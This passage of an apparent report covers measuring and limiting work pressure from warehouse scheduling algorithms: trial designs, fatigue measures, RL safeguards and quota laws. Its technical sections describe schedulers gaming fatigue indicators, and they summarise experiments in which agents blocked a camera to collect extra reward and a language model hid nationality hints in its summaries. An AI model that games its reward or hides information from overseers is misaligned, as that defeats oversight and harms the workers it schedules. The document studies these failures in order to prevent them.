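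A scheduler that pushes fresh pickers could have a positive immediate effect through workers and a negative delayed one, and a one-week trial would mostly measure the immediate effect. The analyst also has to decide which variables describe the worker. If pace is the only intermediate variable, the effect of tiredness from yesterday's heavy lifting will be counted as a delayed direct effect, meaning one that doesn't act through the worker.

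### Choosing a trial

Randomizing whole sites is the best design for measuring slow effects, because it keeps the two groups of workers apart and lets fatigue, skill and resignations build up for months. But few firms have many comparable sites. Suppose output varies between sites with a standard deviation of 8 items an hour, after adjusting for earlier output. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the trial needs about 7 sites in each group to detect a difference of 12 items an hour, and about 41 to detect a difference of 5.

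Measuring a change in injury rates requires far more workers. If 6 in 100 workers have a recorded injury each year, detecting a rise to 6.6 in 100 takes roughly 27,000 workers in each group for a year, even if the sites are otherwise identical. Most trials will have to measure pain, fatigue and lifting loads as signs of harm instead.

A switchback trial, the design that Lyft used, turns the scheduler on and off for a whole site, so that each site serves as its own comparison. But the effects of one period carry over into the next. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, studied systems in which the influence of the past fades at a steady rate. They found that, with carryover, a standard switchback must run eight times as long to halve its error, compared with four times as long without it. Discarding the data from just after each switch removes most of this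 disadvantage. That would help with tiredness that fades overnight, but not with a back injury that lasts for months.

Switchbacks can also make a result look more precise than it is. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that they may yield many observations but few independent assignments. A warehouse that switches weekly for 12 weeks may record millions of scans, but it has only 12 assignments, and a heat wave in two of those weeks could distort the result. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) randomizes many units and time periods together. Its units are items in online experiments, but a company could alternate policies across several warehouses in the same way, so that hot weeks fall under both policies.

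The firm also needs to know how long carryover lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of switchbacks to find out. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024), however, lists large carryover effects among the reasons not to use a switchback design.

In a study of fatigue, however, carryover is one of the effects the trial should detect. If pickers are slower than usual on their first day back under the reference policy, the new scheduler probably tired them, just as busy spells seemed to tire the hospital transporters. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* includes a test for carryover that assumes people don't react to a switch before it happens. Pickers who know that a hard week starts on Monday may save their strength on Friday, so the firm should keep the order of the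 switches secret or run the paper's separate test for anticipation.

To create a holdout group, the firm adopts the scheduler but keeps a few randomly chosen workers or sites on the reference policy, perhaps for a year. This costs the firm little and can detect ratcheting targets or a slow rise in resignations. Holding out individual workers can distort the comparison, because they share aisles and often targets with everyone else. If the target follows the whole building's average, a faster majority raises it for the holdout group too. Holding out whole sites avoids most of this problem if the firm calculates their targets separately.

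In a staggered roll-out, sites adopt the scheduler in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Managers may accept this more readily because every site eventually gets the system, but the comparison disappears once the last site adopts it. Sites that adopted early are a poor substitute. Suppose output at an early site falls by 3 items as people tire, in the same month that a late site gains 5 by adopting the scheduler. Comparing the two sites gives an apparent gain of 8, so fatigue at the early site makes the scheduler look better.

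It makes sense to stagger the roll-out and keep a few whole sites off the system for a year. The firm can also check the replay by turning off the on-screen timers and freezing the targets at their old level at some randomly chosen adopting sites. If those sites produce about 105 items an hour while the other adopting sites produce 112, the replay was roughly right. If they produce 110, the better assignments may raise output more than the replay indicated, or people may be hurrying for another reason. Task times at those sites would show which.

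### Weight and lifting

Warehouses' records of what each person lifts need cleaning before an analyst can use them. In their study of Danish warehouses, Bláfoss and colleagues received full lists of items from some retail chains and only daily totals from others. For the full lists, they agreed with site managers on what counted as an unrealistically high figure, to remove goods that nobody had lifted by hand.

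Total weight doesn't distinguish a box at waist height from one on the floor at the back of a shelf. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) publishes a lifting equation that does. It starts from 23 kg, the most that it recommends under ideal conditions, and multiplies this by six factors, each between 0 and 1:

recommended limit = 23 kg × reach × height × vertical travel × twisting × frequency × grip

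The lifting index is the actual weight divided by this limit, and a value above 1 indicates a raised risk of back pain. Suppose a picker moves 4 kg boxes with a good grip and no twisting, at a height of 75 cm and 50 cm in front of her ankles. The reach factor is 0.5 and every other factor except frequency is 1, so the limit is 11.5 kg times the frequency factor. At four lifts a minute for most of an eight-hour day, that factor is 0.45, the limit is 5.2 kg and the index is about 0.8. If only the pace changes, to six lifts a minute, the factor falls to 0.27 and the limit to 3.1 kg, which raises the index to 1.3.

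The equation covers two-handed lifts in a working day of up to eight hours, so it doesn't fit a ten-hour shift of picking small items with one hand. Records can supply weight, shelf height and frequency, but someone has to observe a sample of lifts to estimate reach and twisting.

### Ratings and heart rate

Researchers often ask workers to rate their exertion on the Borg scale, which runs from 6 (rest) to 20 (maximal exertion). People sometimes multiply the rating by ten to estimate heart rate, but *Perceived physical exertion in senior workers performing heavy manual tasks* (Stjernbrandt, Öhrner and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak connection between the two in 126 Swedish construction workers, kitchen workers, cleaners and assistant nurses aged 50 or over. The correlation between ratings and average heart rate was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

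Ten extra heartbeats a minute was associated with a rating only about 0.3 points higher. Ratings were 2.6 points higher with high stress during the day and 3.4 points higher with very poor sleep, although only three people reported sleeping that badly. Neither measure can replace the other, even though part of the mismatch may arise because workers rated the whole shift while the heart-rate data covered only its first six hours.

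Ratings also reflect stress, which is partly an advantage when testing a scheduler, because a scheduler can cause stress. If workers are randomized into large groups, bad sleep for unrelated reasons should be about equally common in each. Heart rate is limited in a different way, because its relationship to biomechanical risk (the strain on joints and muscles) is still unclear, according to *Advancing Occupational Medicine through Wearable Technology*. A picker who slowly lifts heavy crates could have a lower heart rate but a much sorer back than one who walks briskly with light parcels.

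Asking workers again the next morning shows whether they have recovered. Bláfoss and colleagues used plain questions such as "How tired are you in the body this morning?" In their study, only back pain, not fatigue, clearly rose with the weight lifted, so a trial should ask about both.

### How accurate wearable estimates are

Sensors could spare workers these questions if their estimates were accurate enough. But physical fatigue has no accepted biological marker, so every study has to choose a benchmark for its estimates. *Towards automated physical fatigue monitoring and prediction among construction workers* (Umer, Yu and colleagues, 2023) criticized many earlier studies for choosing unsuitable benchmarks, a problem that persists in newer work.

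*Wearable network for multilevel physical fatigue prediction in manufacturing workers* (Mohapatra, Aravind and colleagues, 2024) estimates fatigue from wearable sensors. In the main experiment, 43 people, mostly students, did factory tasks for about an hour in weighted vests and rated their fatigue from 0 to 10. The sensor estimates missed these ratings by 2.27 points on average. The estimates were about 21% better for people whose data had helped to train the model, so a firm might first have to collect ratings from each worker. In real factories, the team lost a quarter of the data because of sweat and poor skin contact.

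The newer results look better, mostly because the tests were easier. *Machine-Learning-Based Fatigue Trend Analysis on IMU Wearable Sensor Data* (Keränen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) used motion sensors on five construction workers who carried bricks and cement for 30 to 60 minutes. The average error was 0.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the same workers appeared in both the training and the test data. The workers rated their effort only at the start, middle and end, and the researchers filled in the values between by drawing straight lines. If effort rose steadily, a model could do well by estimating how long someone had been working.

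*Early detection of physical fatigue in industry using wearable sensors* (Albarran Morillo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that put smartwatches on 43 operators who inspected and packed medicines in Colombia. The study's classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. A fuzzy-logic rule generated the benchmark labels, without operators being asked during the shift how tired they were. The score therefore shows that the classifier can reproduce the rule's labels, which may or may not match how tired the operators were.

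*Feasibility of mechanomyography-based fatigue classification for passive lower-limb exoskeleton evaluation*, a 2026 pilot with five people who wore leg exoskeletons, reports an average accuracy of 91%. But most of its measurements came from periods classed as fatigued, and the published figures imply that labeling every measurement "fatigued" would have been about 81% accurate. For one person, the system correctly identified only a third of the unfatigued periods. The correlation between its output and participants' exertion ratings was only 0.48.

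*Real-Time Physiological Fatigue Prediction for Human–Robot Collaborative Manufacturing Using Wearable Sensor Fusion* (Urrea, 2026) reports 89% accuracy on workers not in the training data, but those workers were simulated. Three variables that need no sensor added five percentage points. Albarran Morillo and colleagues also improved their classifier by adding information such as age, experience, task load and shift.

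Workload data is easy to collect, but a fatigue estimate that uses it is unsuitable for judging a scheduler. If the model has learned that more items mean more fatigue, its estimate will rise whenever the scheduler assigns more items, whether or not anyone is more tired. It could also underestimate fatigue when a schedule exhausts people with fewer items.

A watch's software update during a long trial could also be mistaken for a change in the workers. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* notes that the technology changes quickly and that proprietary algorithms often prevent outsiders from checking how a watch turns its signals into results. An update would at least affect sites equally if they ran side by side with the same watches. For now, wearables can add detail to a trial, but its main evidence on fatigue should come from ratings.

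### Pace, breaks, overrides and resignations

The easiest way to measure pace is to compare the time between scans on similar tasks. (The section on legal limits covers the French regulator's objections to such indicators.) Workers' tricks, such as scanning printed barcodes, distort these times, so a researcher should also time a small sample of tasks in person. The scan log also shows the last scan before each break and the first one after it. If the typical gap between those two scans shrinks from 15 minutes to 13 for a 15-minute break under the new scheduler, workers are probably cutting their breaks short. Only a survey can detect bathroom visits that workers put off.

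A fall in the override rate, the share of instructions that workers reject, may mean that the instructions have improved or that workers have become afraid to refuse them. To tell these apart, the firm can ask experienced pickers who are not in the trial to judge a random sample of instructions. If workers used to override the instructions that these pickers judge to be bad and now follow them, they have become more obedient.

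Resignations are hard to fake, and they matter because an optimizer can improve its results by replacing tired workers. But they appear late and depend partly on what other local employers pay. The firm should count resignations by length of service and keep the leavers' last ratings in the analysis, so that the average rating doesn't improve just because exhausted people leave.

*Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* finds no standard, validated tool for measuring workers' experience of the software itself. It recommends building on the existing Algorithmic Management Questionnaire, though some of the questions suit delivery platforms better than ordinary workplaces.

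### When the scheduler learns to move the indicator

A measure that works well in a trial can fail once the scheduler is rewarded for improving it. Suppose a scheduler chooses among 20 schedules that would all leave workers at 5 on a fatigue scale from 0 to 10. The sensors' estimate for each schedule has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 1.3. A scheduler rewarded for low estimated fatigue selects that schedule, and the firm reports a large improvement although nobody is less tired.

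Validation studies don't rule this out, because they measure the average error over ordinary work, while an optimizer selects the assignments for which the estimate is too low. If the estimate depends on heart rate, for example, the optimizer could replace brisk walking with slow, heavy lifting. If it depends on a Friday survey, the optimizer could learn to assign light work on Thursdays.

Managers can produce the same result without software. Some factory workers in the study by Mohapatra and colleagues were reluctant to report higher fatigue, and the researchers point out that such reports may attract management's attention. If a manager's bonus depends on the ratings, that reluctance will probably grow.

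The main safeguard is to keep at least one measure of the workers' condition out of both the scheduler's reward and managers' targets. It should differ in kind from the measure the scheduler optimizes, and the firm should collect it at random times. If estimated fatigue falls while next-morning pain stays the same, the scheduler has probably learned to lower the estimate without reducing fatigue.

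### Measurement as surveillance

Detecting pressure requires data about people, and the firm can use the same data to apply more pressure. A record of each picker's task times makes the replay possible, but also makes it easy to discipline the slowest pickers. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* cites an International Labour Organization report in which the intensification of work appeared to be directly linked to monitoring systems. A trial that installs new sensors only at the sites with the new scheduler therefore could not separate the effect of the scheduler from the effect of being watched, so both groups should get the same sensors.

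*Advancing Occupational Medicine through Wearable Technology* notes that heart-rate data from body sensors may have to cover workers' time off as well as their shifts. Keränen and colleagues consider motion data less intrusive than heart rate or cameras. It does reveal less about a worker's health, but it also records every pause.

A firm can learn a lot about a schedule without tracking every worker. If fatigue ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, replies from about 170 randomly chosen workers give a site's average to within 0.3 points, with 95% confidence. An outside researcher or a works council can hold the individual answers and pass on only averages for large groups. The task times used in the replay need a worker code but not a name. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* reports that collective representation has helped workers negotiate limits on algorithmic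 control and protect their privacy.

The order of the measurements matters too. In a case described in *HURMAT*, a method for assessing fatigue, researchers used motion sensors on pickers only after interviews, a pain questionnaire and the Borg scale had identified physical fatigue as the main problem. All the workers already had pain or discomfort, in places such as the lower back, neck and shoulders, and they suggested automating tasks and making the boxes lighter. A firm that gets such answers has good reason to act on them before buying sensors.

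### A minimal set of measures

Most of what a firm needs for its decisions is in its existing records, and a short survey can supply the rest.

| Measure | Source | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Output under each policy, and output replayed at the old pace | Task records from a randomized trial | Whether the scheduler is worth keeping if people don't work faster |
| Weight lifted per person per hour, with a lifting index for the hardest tasks | Product and task records, plus a sample of observed lifts | Whether to limit or share out heavy items |
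| Back pain and bodily fatigue the next morning | Short survey of a random sample, kept out of the reward | Whether to pause or extend the roll-out |
| Length of breaks, and trouble taking them | Site totals from the scanner log, plus the same survey | Whether to lower the target or turn off timers |
| Overrides of good and bad instructions | Task records and a small expert review | Whether to improve the instructions or relax their enforcement |
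| Resignations and injuries by length of service | Personnel and injury records, for at least a year | Whether to keep the scheduler permanently |

The firm should decide before the trial what result would make it stop, for example a rise of half a point in next-morning back pain. It also has to interpret the measures together. If 7 of the 12 extra items come from changes in workers and pain rises, the firm can keep the new assignments, freeze the targets and accept the loss of up to 7 items. If pain falls instead, output may have risen because people are better rested, and the firm has no reason to remove that gain. If all 12 items come from better assignments and pain still rises, the extra output doesn't depend on the harm, so sharing out the heavy items may reduce the pain with little loss of output.

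## Technical limits on pressure

Freezing a target or turning off a timer removes only one way for the scheduler to raise output by hurrying people. Designers can address the problem more generally by changing what the scheduler is scored on or which assignments it may choose.

Researchers have tested most of these methods on simulated people or software tasks, so the made-up worker who is either fresh or tired is a useful first check. When she is fresh, she handles 130 units in a shift if pushed and 100 at a steady pace. When she is tired, she handles 95 if pushed and 60 at a steady pace.

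### A charge for tired shifts

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the score for every shift that a worker starts tired. With a long horizon and no turnover, steady work already scores best, so the penalty matters mainly when workers leave and replacing them does not lower the scheduler's score. If half of the tired workers leave after each pushed shift, constant pushing averages 106.7 units, and workers are tired in two-thirds of shifts. With a penalty of c units, constant pushing averages 106.7 − 2c/3, which falls below the 100 units from steady work when c exceeds 10.

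The right charge depends on conditions that the designers don't control. If a share p of tired workers leaves after each pushed shift, the charge has to exceed 30p − 5. A charge of 12 is enough when half leave, but when 70% leave, it has to exceed 16. If half leave and the firm notices only half of the tired shifts, it has to charge more than 20 units for each one it notices.

This charge would not affect a scheduler that plans only one shift at a time, because it applies to the next shift, when the worker is tired. The firm would have to charge for leaving the worker tired at the end of a shift. That charge must exceed 35 units, the extra output from pushing someone who is already tired.

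### Constraints that adjust the charge

In constrained RL, designers set a limit and training finds the charge. Suppose that workers may be tired in at most 20% of shifts. The method combines output and the limit in one expression, called a Lagrangian:

L = average output + λ × (0.20 − share of tired shifts)

The multiplier λ acts as the charge per tired shift. Sengupta and colleagues describe training as a game between a "learner", which looks for the policy with the highest L at the current λ, and a "regulator", which measures that policy and updates the multiplier:

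new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (share of tired shifts − 0.20))

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. The charge rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays below it, but it never becomes negative. If more workers start to leave and pushing becomes more profitable, further training raises the charge without anyone recalculating it.

Zhang and colleagues' system for dividing cases between an AI and a human expert uses two multipliers, one for an upper limit on the expert's workload and one for a lower limit. To have the AI handle about 40% of cases, for example, they required the expert's share to stay between 55% and 65%. A lower limit could also keep a scheduler from withholding work from people who recover slowly.

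With free replacement and η = 10, training on the made-up worker starts with λ at zero, and the learner always pushes. Workers are tired in 67% of shifts, 47 percentage points over the 20% limit, so λ rises by about 4.7 each round and reaches 14 after three rounds. Steady work now scores best, so the learner switches to it and nobody is tired. λ then falls by 2 each round until it drops below 10, and the learner pushes again. Over many rounds, the learner pushes in 30% of them, so workers are tired in 20% of shifts on average (30% of 67%), which meets the limit.

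### Limits that hold only on average

In that run, however, workers are tired in either two-thirds of shifts or none, depending on the round. Sengupta and colleagues call this problem error cancellation. In their example, a safe zone has danger on both sides, and a mixture of policies that alternates between left and right is always in danger even though its average position looks safe. In their warehouse simulation, the multiplier for the queues at human stations rose and fell as successive policies broke the limit and then met it.

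Their remedy counts any excess in full and gives no credit for staying below the limit:

excess = max(0, share of tired shifts − 0.20)

An easy round then can't make up for an exhausting one, so the average excess is near zero only if most rounds nearly obey the limit. Sengupta and colleagues prove that training then produces at least one policy whose L is close to the best achievable, so a firm doesn't need to deploy a mixture. Even without the remedy, their simulations regularly produced single policies that met all four limits. They also suggest setting limits somewhat stricter than necessary.

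The remedy prevents cancellation between policies, but cancellation between people is still possible because Sengupta and colleagues limit the total queue at human stations over a whole simulated run. A short queue at one station can therefore offset a long one at another.

Suppose a one-shift scheduler directs ten workers and may leave at most 20% of them tired after each shift. If two are already tired, it can push them again for 95 units each and keep the other eight at a steady pace for 100 each, a total of 990 units. Or it can let the tired two recover at 60 units each, push two fresh workers for 130 each, and keep the other six steady at 100 each, a total of 980. The first option produces more, so the scheduler keeps the same two people permanently tired while meeting the limit exactly.

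A long horizon doesn't solve this if replacing workers is free. The best plan is to push whoever holds three of the ten jobs and refill those jobs as people quit. On average, two of those three workers are tired, so the team again meets the 20% limit, and output averages 102 units per worker.

The limit therefore has to apply to each person. If no one may be tired in more than one of any five consecutive shifts, even a one-shift scheduler has to give each worker at least three steady shifts and a recovery shift for every push. Output then averages 98 units per worker, one fewer than when the same two people are always tired.

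### No credit for changes in workers

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes a way to remove the influence incentive itself. Designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. The system then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action. In the earlier split of a gain in output, the system gets credit for the direct effect but not for the effect through workers.

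*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* gives the example of an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent could clear it by shoving them into a river. If the agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, shoving them gains nothing, and the agent takes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent uses the short path, so it can respond to a change without having a reason to cause it.

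The method fails for fatigue. Suppose the objective scores every shift as if the worker were always fresh. Pushing her then scores 130 units per shift and steady work scores 100, so the system always pushes, even though she handles only 95 units per shift after the first. An ordinary optimizer with a long horizon and no turnover would have kept her fresh, so the new objective removes an incentive to influence her fatigue that had protected her. Treating her as always tired doesn't help, because pushing still scores more (95 versus 60).

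Removing an incentive to change fatigue does not prevent fatigue. The paper sets the condition that the delicate part must be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it. Fatigue isn't stable, because ordinary work tires people whether or not the scheduler gains from it.

The paper's experiment, which used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, had a similar problem. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But interests still drifted, because users came to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

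Targets, beliefs and compliance are better candidates. Suppose a firm bases next week's target on this week's output. A scheduler could give everyone easy racks this week, which raises output and therefore the target, and then score higher next week when people hurry to meet it. If the objective calculates next week's output as though the target hadn't changed, raising the target doesn't improve the scheduler's score. Similarly, the score of software that sends messages to workers would exclude any increase in output that came from the messages making them fear for their jobs.

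The method has a drawback for compliance, because the scheduler would also get no credit when clearer instructions make people more willing to follow them. A target that follows average output can rise even when no scheduler is optimizing for a higher target.

The calculation also needs a causal model of the workplace. When effects last more than one step, experiments alone aren't enough to find the missing figure, so the paper suggests calculating it in a simulator, much like the replay of new assignments.

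### Penalties on induced change

If designers can predict how a system will change people, they can penalize the change directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did this for simulated users whose preferences shift with what they see. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change preferences. They then chose changes they considered reasonably safe, such as no change or the change random recommendations would cause.

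Their training objective adds three scores for engagement with the same recommendations: how much users engage now, how much they would engage if they still had their original preferences, and how much they would engage if they had previously been shown random recommendations.

| Score for the recommendations | Ordinary RL | RL with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Under users' actual preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
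| Under their original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty kept users much closer to the preferences they would otherwise have had. It reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight. These results come from training with access to the simulated users' true behavior. With only the learned model, the method still worked and ranked the two systems correctly, but the model made ordinary RL look safer than it was, giving it a total score of 8.91 instead of 6.33. A firm that relies on a learned model of fatigue could make the same mistake.

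A warehouse can't simply copy this objective. It has to penalize the change in fatigue itself. The objective works for preferences because recommendations tailored to someone's altered tastes score badly under the old ones. But pushing a tired worker scores well if the calculation assumes she is fresh. If both safe versions of the made-up worker are fresh, constant pushing would score 95 + 130 + 130 = 355 in the long run, and steady work only 300.

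The penalty also needs a suitable reference policy, or it could discourage letting exhausted people recover. The firm can avoid this by penalizing only increases in fatigue. This is harder to do for changes in preferences because people may disagree about which direction is worse.

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues also examine a stricter rule that forbids any departure from how people would have changed without the system. In most of their examples, the rule allowed the system only to do nothing. In a warehouse, it would also forbid schedules that leave pickers better rested.

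### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

A one-shift horizon removes the incentive to change workers for the sake of later shifts, but it also makes the scheduler ignore the exhaustion it causes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose adding an overseer's judgment of each action's future effects:

score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Suppose the overseer knows that the made-up worker, at a steady pace, will handle 40 more units in the next shift if she starts it fresh. The overseer adds 40 units to the score of every assignment that leaves her fresh. Steady work then scores 140 against 130 for pushing when she is fresh, and 100 against 95 when she is tired. The scheduler chooses steady work in both cases without planning ahead.

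The overseer's estimate doesn't need to be exact, because any bonus above 35 gives the same result. A bonus between 30 and 35 would keep fresh workers fresh but also keep tired workers tired.

The result depends on what the overseer values. If replacement is free and the overseer cares only about output, a fresh worker is worth about 23 units more than a tired one under constant pushing, because half of the tired workers will soon be gone. A bonus of 23 is too small to stop the scheduler from pushing. If a manager doesn't count the harm to workers, the software wouldn't count it either.

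Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on software agents, including in a task where an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for extra reward. An agent that planned only one step ahead and received accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task well.

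In another test, a language model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that knowing the nationality improved the score. Ordinary RL taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the short-horizon method did not. But the hints came back when the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries.

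Approval therefore must not depend on the results of the action. If a manager waits for next week's pick rate before approving this week's schedule, the scheduler again gains from anything that raises next week's rate. The same problem arises when a firm copies settings from its most productive sites.

The method also doesn't help when the undesired behavior is rewarded immediately. Hurrying people raises output within the same shift, so only the overseer's approval can outweigh that gain. Farquhar and colleagues add that the system still has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. In their 2025 paper, they wrote that the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and was meant for more capable ones.

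### Time standards, caps, rest and refusal

Some limits, such as fixed time standards, don't require a new training method. The firm measures once how long each kind of task takes at a sustainable pace, then scores the scheduler by how little standard time its assignments need to fill a given set of orders. Shorter walks improve this score, but hurrying doesn't. In the earlier example of a 12-item gain, the scheduler would get credit only for the 5 items that came from better assignments. The firm can still use actual times to predict when a picker will be ready for the next robot, as long as it leaves them out of the score.

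Such a score rewards the scheduler neither for pushing the made-up worker nor for letting her rest. The scheduler could even send her to the shelves with the heaviest items all day because those shelves are close together. The standards should therefore include recovery time after heavy items.

Fixed standards also need a rule against ratcheting. The firm may revise them when equipment, layout or products change, but not because people worked faster. In the earlier example, where two workers handle 90 and 110 items an hour, a fixed target of 100 leads the slower worker towards 100 instead of 110. Workers also no longer have a reason to hide how fast they can work. But the rule doesn't help if the first standard was too high, or if the firm treats every small change in layout as a reason to time people again.

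A per-worker cap limits how much one person may do, such as how many items they pick or how much weight they lift. If the software removes assignments over the cap before the optimizer chooses, the optimizer can't select them, however much they would raise output. Amazon's Project Elderwand proposed a per-worker cap of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift.

Kim and Jung calculate work and break schedules that keep order pickers' estimated accumulated fatigue below an upper limit. The schedules are for groups of temporary workers with similar age and experience, so a limit that suits the group could still be too high for some members. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes a planner that estimates a person's fatigue from motion tracking. The planner gives tasks to a robot when the estimate passes a safe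 limit and returns them once the person has recovered.

A cap on a whole shift still allows bursts of fast work. A picker could reach 1,940 picks in less than five hours at 400 an hour, so the firm needs an hourly cap as well. An optimizer may also push workers toward the cap, as with the burnout threshold in Banerjee's simulated platform.

Caps require data about people, which many scheduling systems lack. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) finds that these systems usually attach ergonomic risk scores to an operation or workstation at the design stage. Such a system may record that a station is hard on the shoulders but not that the same person has worked there all week. By contrast, *Towards Human-Centric Manufacturing* (You, Ji and Wei) presents a reinforcement learning method for assembly by people and robots that accounts for each worker's changing physical exertion.

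Under guaranteed rest, the scheduler may never push a tired worker. It then gains nothing from free replacement, because in the example people leave only after being pushed while tired. Pushing fresh workers and then letting them recover averages 95 units, so a long-horizon scheduler would choose steady work. A one-shift scheduler would still tire everyone every other shift, and a long-horizon scheduler would do the same if workers handled 80 units in a recovery shift instead of 60.

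What triggers the rest also matters. *Ethically Aligned Opportunistic Scheduling for Productive Laziness* (2019) describes a scheduling agent that recommends work when a person is highly efficient and rest otherwise. Such an agent would push the made-up worker when she is fresh and let her recover when she is tired. She would get less done than by working steadily and would be tired half the time. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026) found that some mental fatigue passes quickly during rest while some builds up slowly. It suggests basing rest on how long a person has worked and adjusting physical tasks to individual capacity.

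A right to refuse needs no fatigue sensor, because the worker decides. Suppose a tired worker can refuse a push and work steadily instead, and does so a fraction q of the time. With free replacement, constant pushing then averages (320 + 60q)/(3 + q) units, which is less than the 100 from steady work when q exceeds one-half. Steady work can therefore be the better plan even if tired workers don't refuse every push.

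However, the right to refuse gives the scheduler a new incentive to influence compliance, since it gains if people refuse less often. It could learn to give fewer hours or worse routes to people who refuse. To prevent this, the firm should keep refusals out of the data the scheduler uses to choose assignments, and regularly check whether people who refuse get worse work.

### Choosing among the limits

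Since these methods protect different things, most firms will need more than one. For order picking, a firm could sensibly start with fixed time standards to remove the gain from hurrying, and per-worker caps and guaranteed rest to limit fatigue. Most of the data for these is already in task records. Charges and constraints based on fatigue itself should wait until the firm can measure it reliably.

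| Method | What it can protect | Data it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | Fatigue or any other measured harm | How often the harm occurs, and how much the scheduler gains from it | The gain grows larger than the charge |
| Constrained RL | Any measured quantity with a limit | Regular measurements, ideally for each worker | The average meets the limit while some people exceed it |
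| Path-specific objective | Targets, beliefs and compliance | A causal model and a reference policy | Ordinary work causes the harm without any incentive |
| Penalty on induced change | Preferences, or fatigue if the penalty applies to it directly | A model of how people change, and a reference policy | The model underestimates the change, or the reference is already harmful |
| Short horizon with approval | Anything the overseer can foresee and values | Judgments made before the results are known | The harm pays off at once, or approval follows output |
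| Fixed time standards, no ratchet | Pace | Task times at a sustainable pace | The standards are too high or leave out recovery |
| Per-worker cap | Physical load | Each person's picks and weight lifted, by the hour | The cap becomes a target, or is too high for some people |
| Guaranteed rest | Recovery | Hours and workload, or reports of tiredness | People tire again after every rest |
| Right to refuse | Whatever the worker notices | A record of refusals that the scheduler can't use | Workers fear the consequences of refusing |

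## Legal and collective limits on pressure

A firm that adopts technical limits can drop them when orders rise. Laws and collective agreements can make limits binding, but only if their wording covers what the software does.

A made-up case helps test the wording. A scheduler controls when robots bring each container to a picker. It learns by trial and error that people pick faster when the next container is already waiting, so it shortens the gaps between containers, and the average time per item falls from 36 seconds to 32. Nobody has set a quota, no screen shows a timer and nobody gets a warning.

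### Quota laws in American warehouses

California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers may not require workers to meet a quota that prevents them from taking meal or rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety law.

Most of the law's other provisions concern disclosure. Employers must give workers a written description of each quota and the penalty for missing it. A worker who believes a quota kept her from taking a break can ask for 90 days of her own speed data. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

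It isn't always clear when a quota "prevents" a break. Suppose a picker must handle 1,800 items in nine working hours, or 200 an hour, and needs 20 minutes of that time for bathroom breaks. She then has to pick about 208 an hour for the rest of the shift. If she can manage that, her employer can argue that the quota didn't prevent her breaks. If she can't work faster than 200 an hour, it did. The same quota could therefore be lawful for one worker and unlawful for another.

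California's warehouse quota law defines a quota as a required work speed, or a required amount of work in a set time, that workers can be punished for missing. In June 2024, the state's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. The fine covered 59,017 violations at $100 each. Amazon appealed, saying it has no fixed quotas and judges workers over a long period against the whole site's performance. The commissioner replied that the law was meant to prevent this kind of peer comparison.

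Whether the law covers peer comparison is arguable. When Amazon compares a picker with her coworkers, she can't know in advance what speed will keep her out of the slowest five percent, so the firm has not specified a required speed. But she can still lose her job for working too slowly, and she has less information than a worker with a written quota. If the law doesn't cover peer comparison, a firm can avoid it by ranking workers instead of setting a number.

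The fine was for missing notices, so it also doesn't show whether AB 701 has made work slower or safer. Amazon's national injury rate fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, but that figure combines states with and without quota laws.

Minnesota's law also requires the state to open an investigation when a site's injury rate is at least 30% above its industry's average. Based on the 2023 national averages, the threshold would be about 6.2 injuries per 100 workers for a warehouse and 12.6 for a courier site. A site with a rate of 6.5 would face an investigation if it were classified as a warehouse but not as a courier site, which gives a firm a reason to care how it classifies its buildings.

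AB 701 would not stop the hypothetical scheduler, because workers face no required speed and no punishment. If managers began to warn the slowest pickers, the comparison would count as a quota under California's reading of the law, but the short gaps could remain. The law also does not cover a ranking that carries no penalty. Stan reports that the OECD's survey found leaderboards visible to other staff in half of US workplaces and 7% of European ones.

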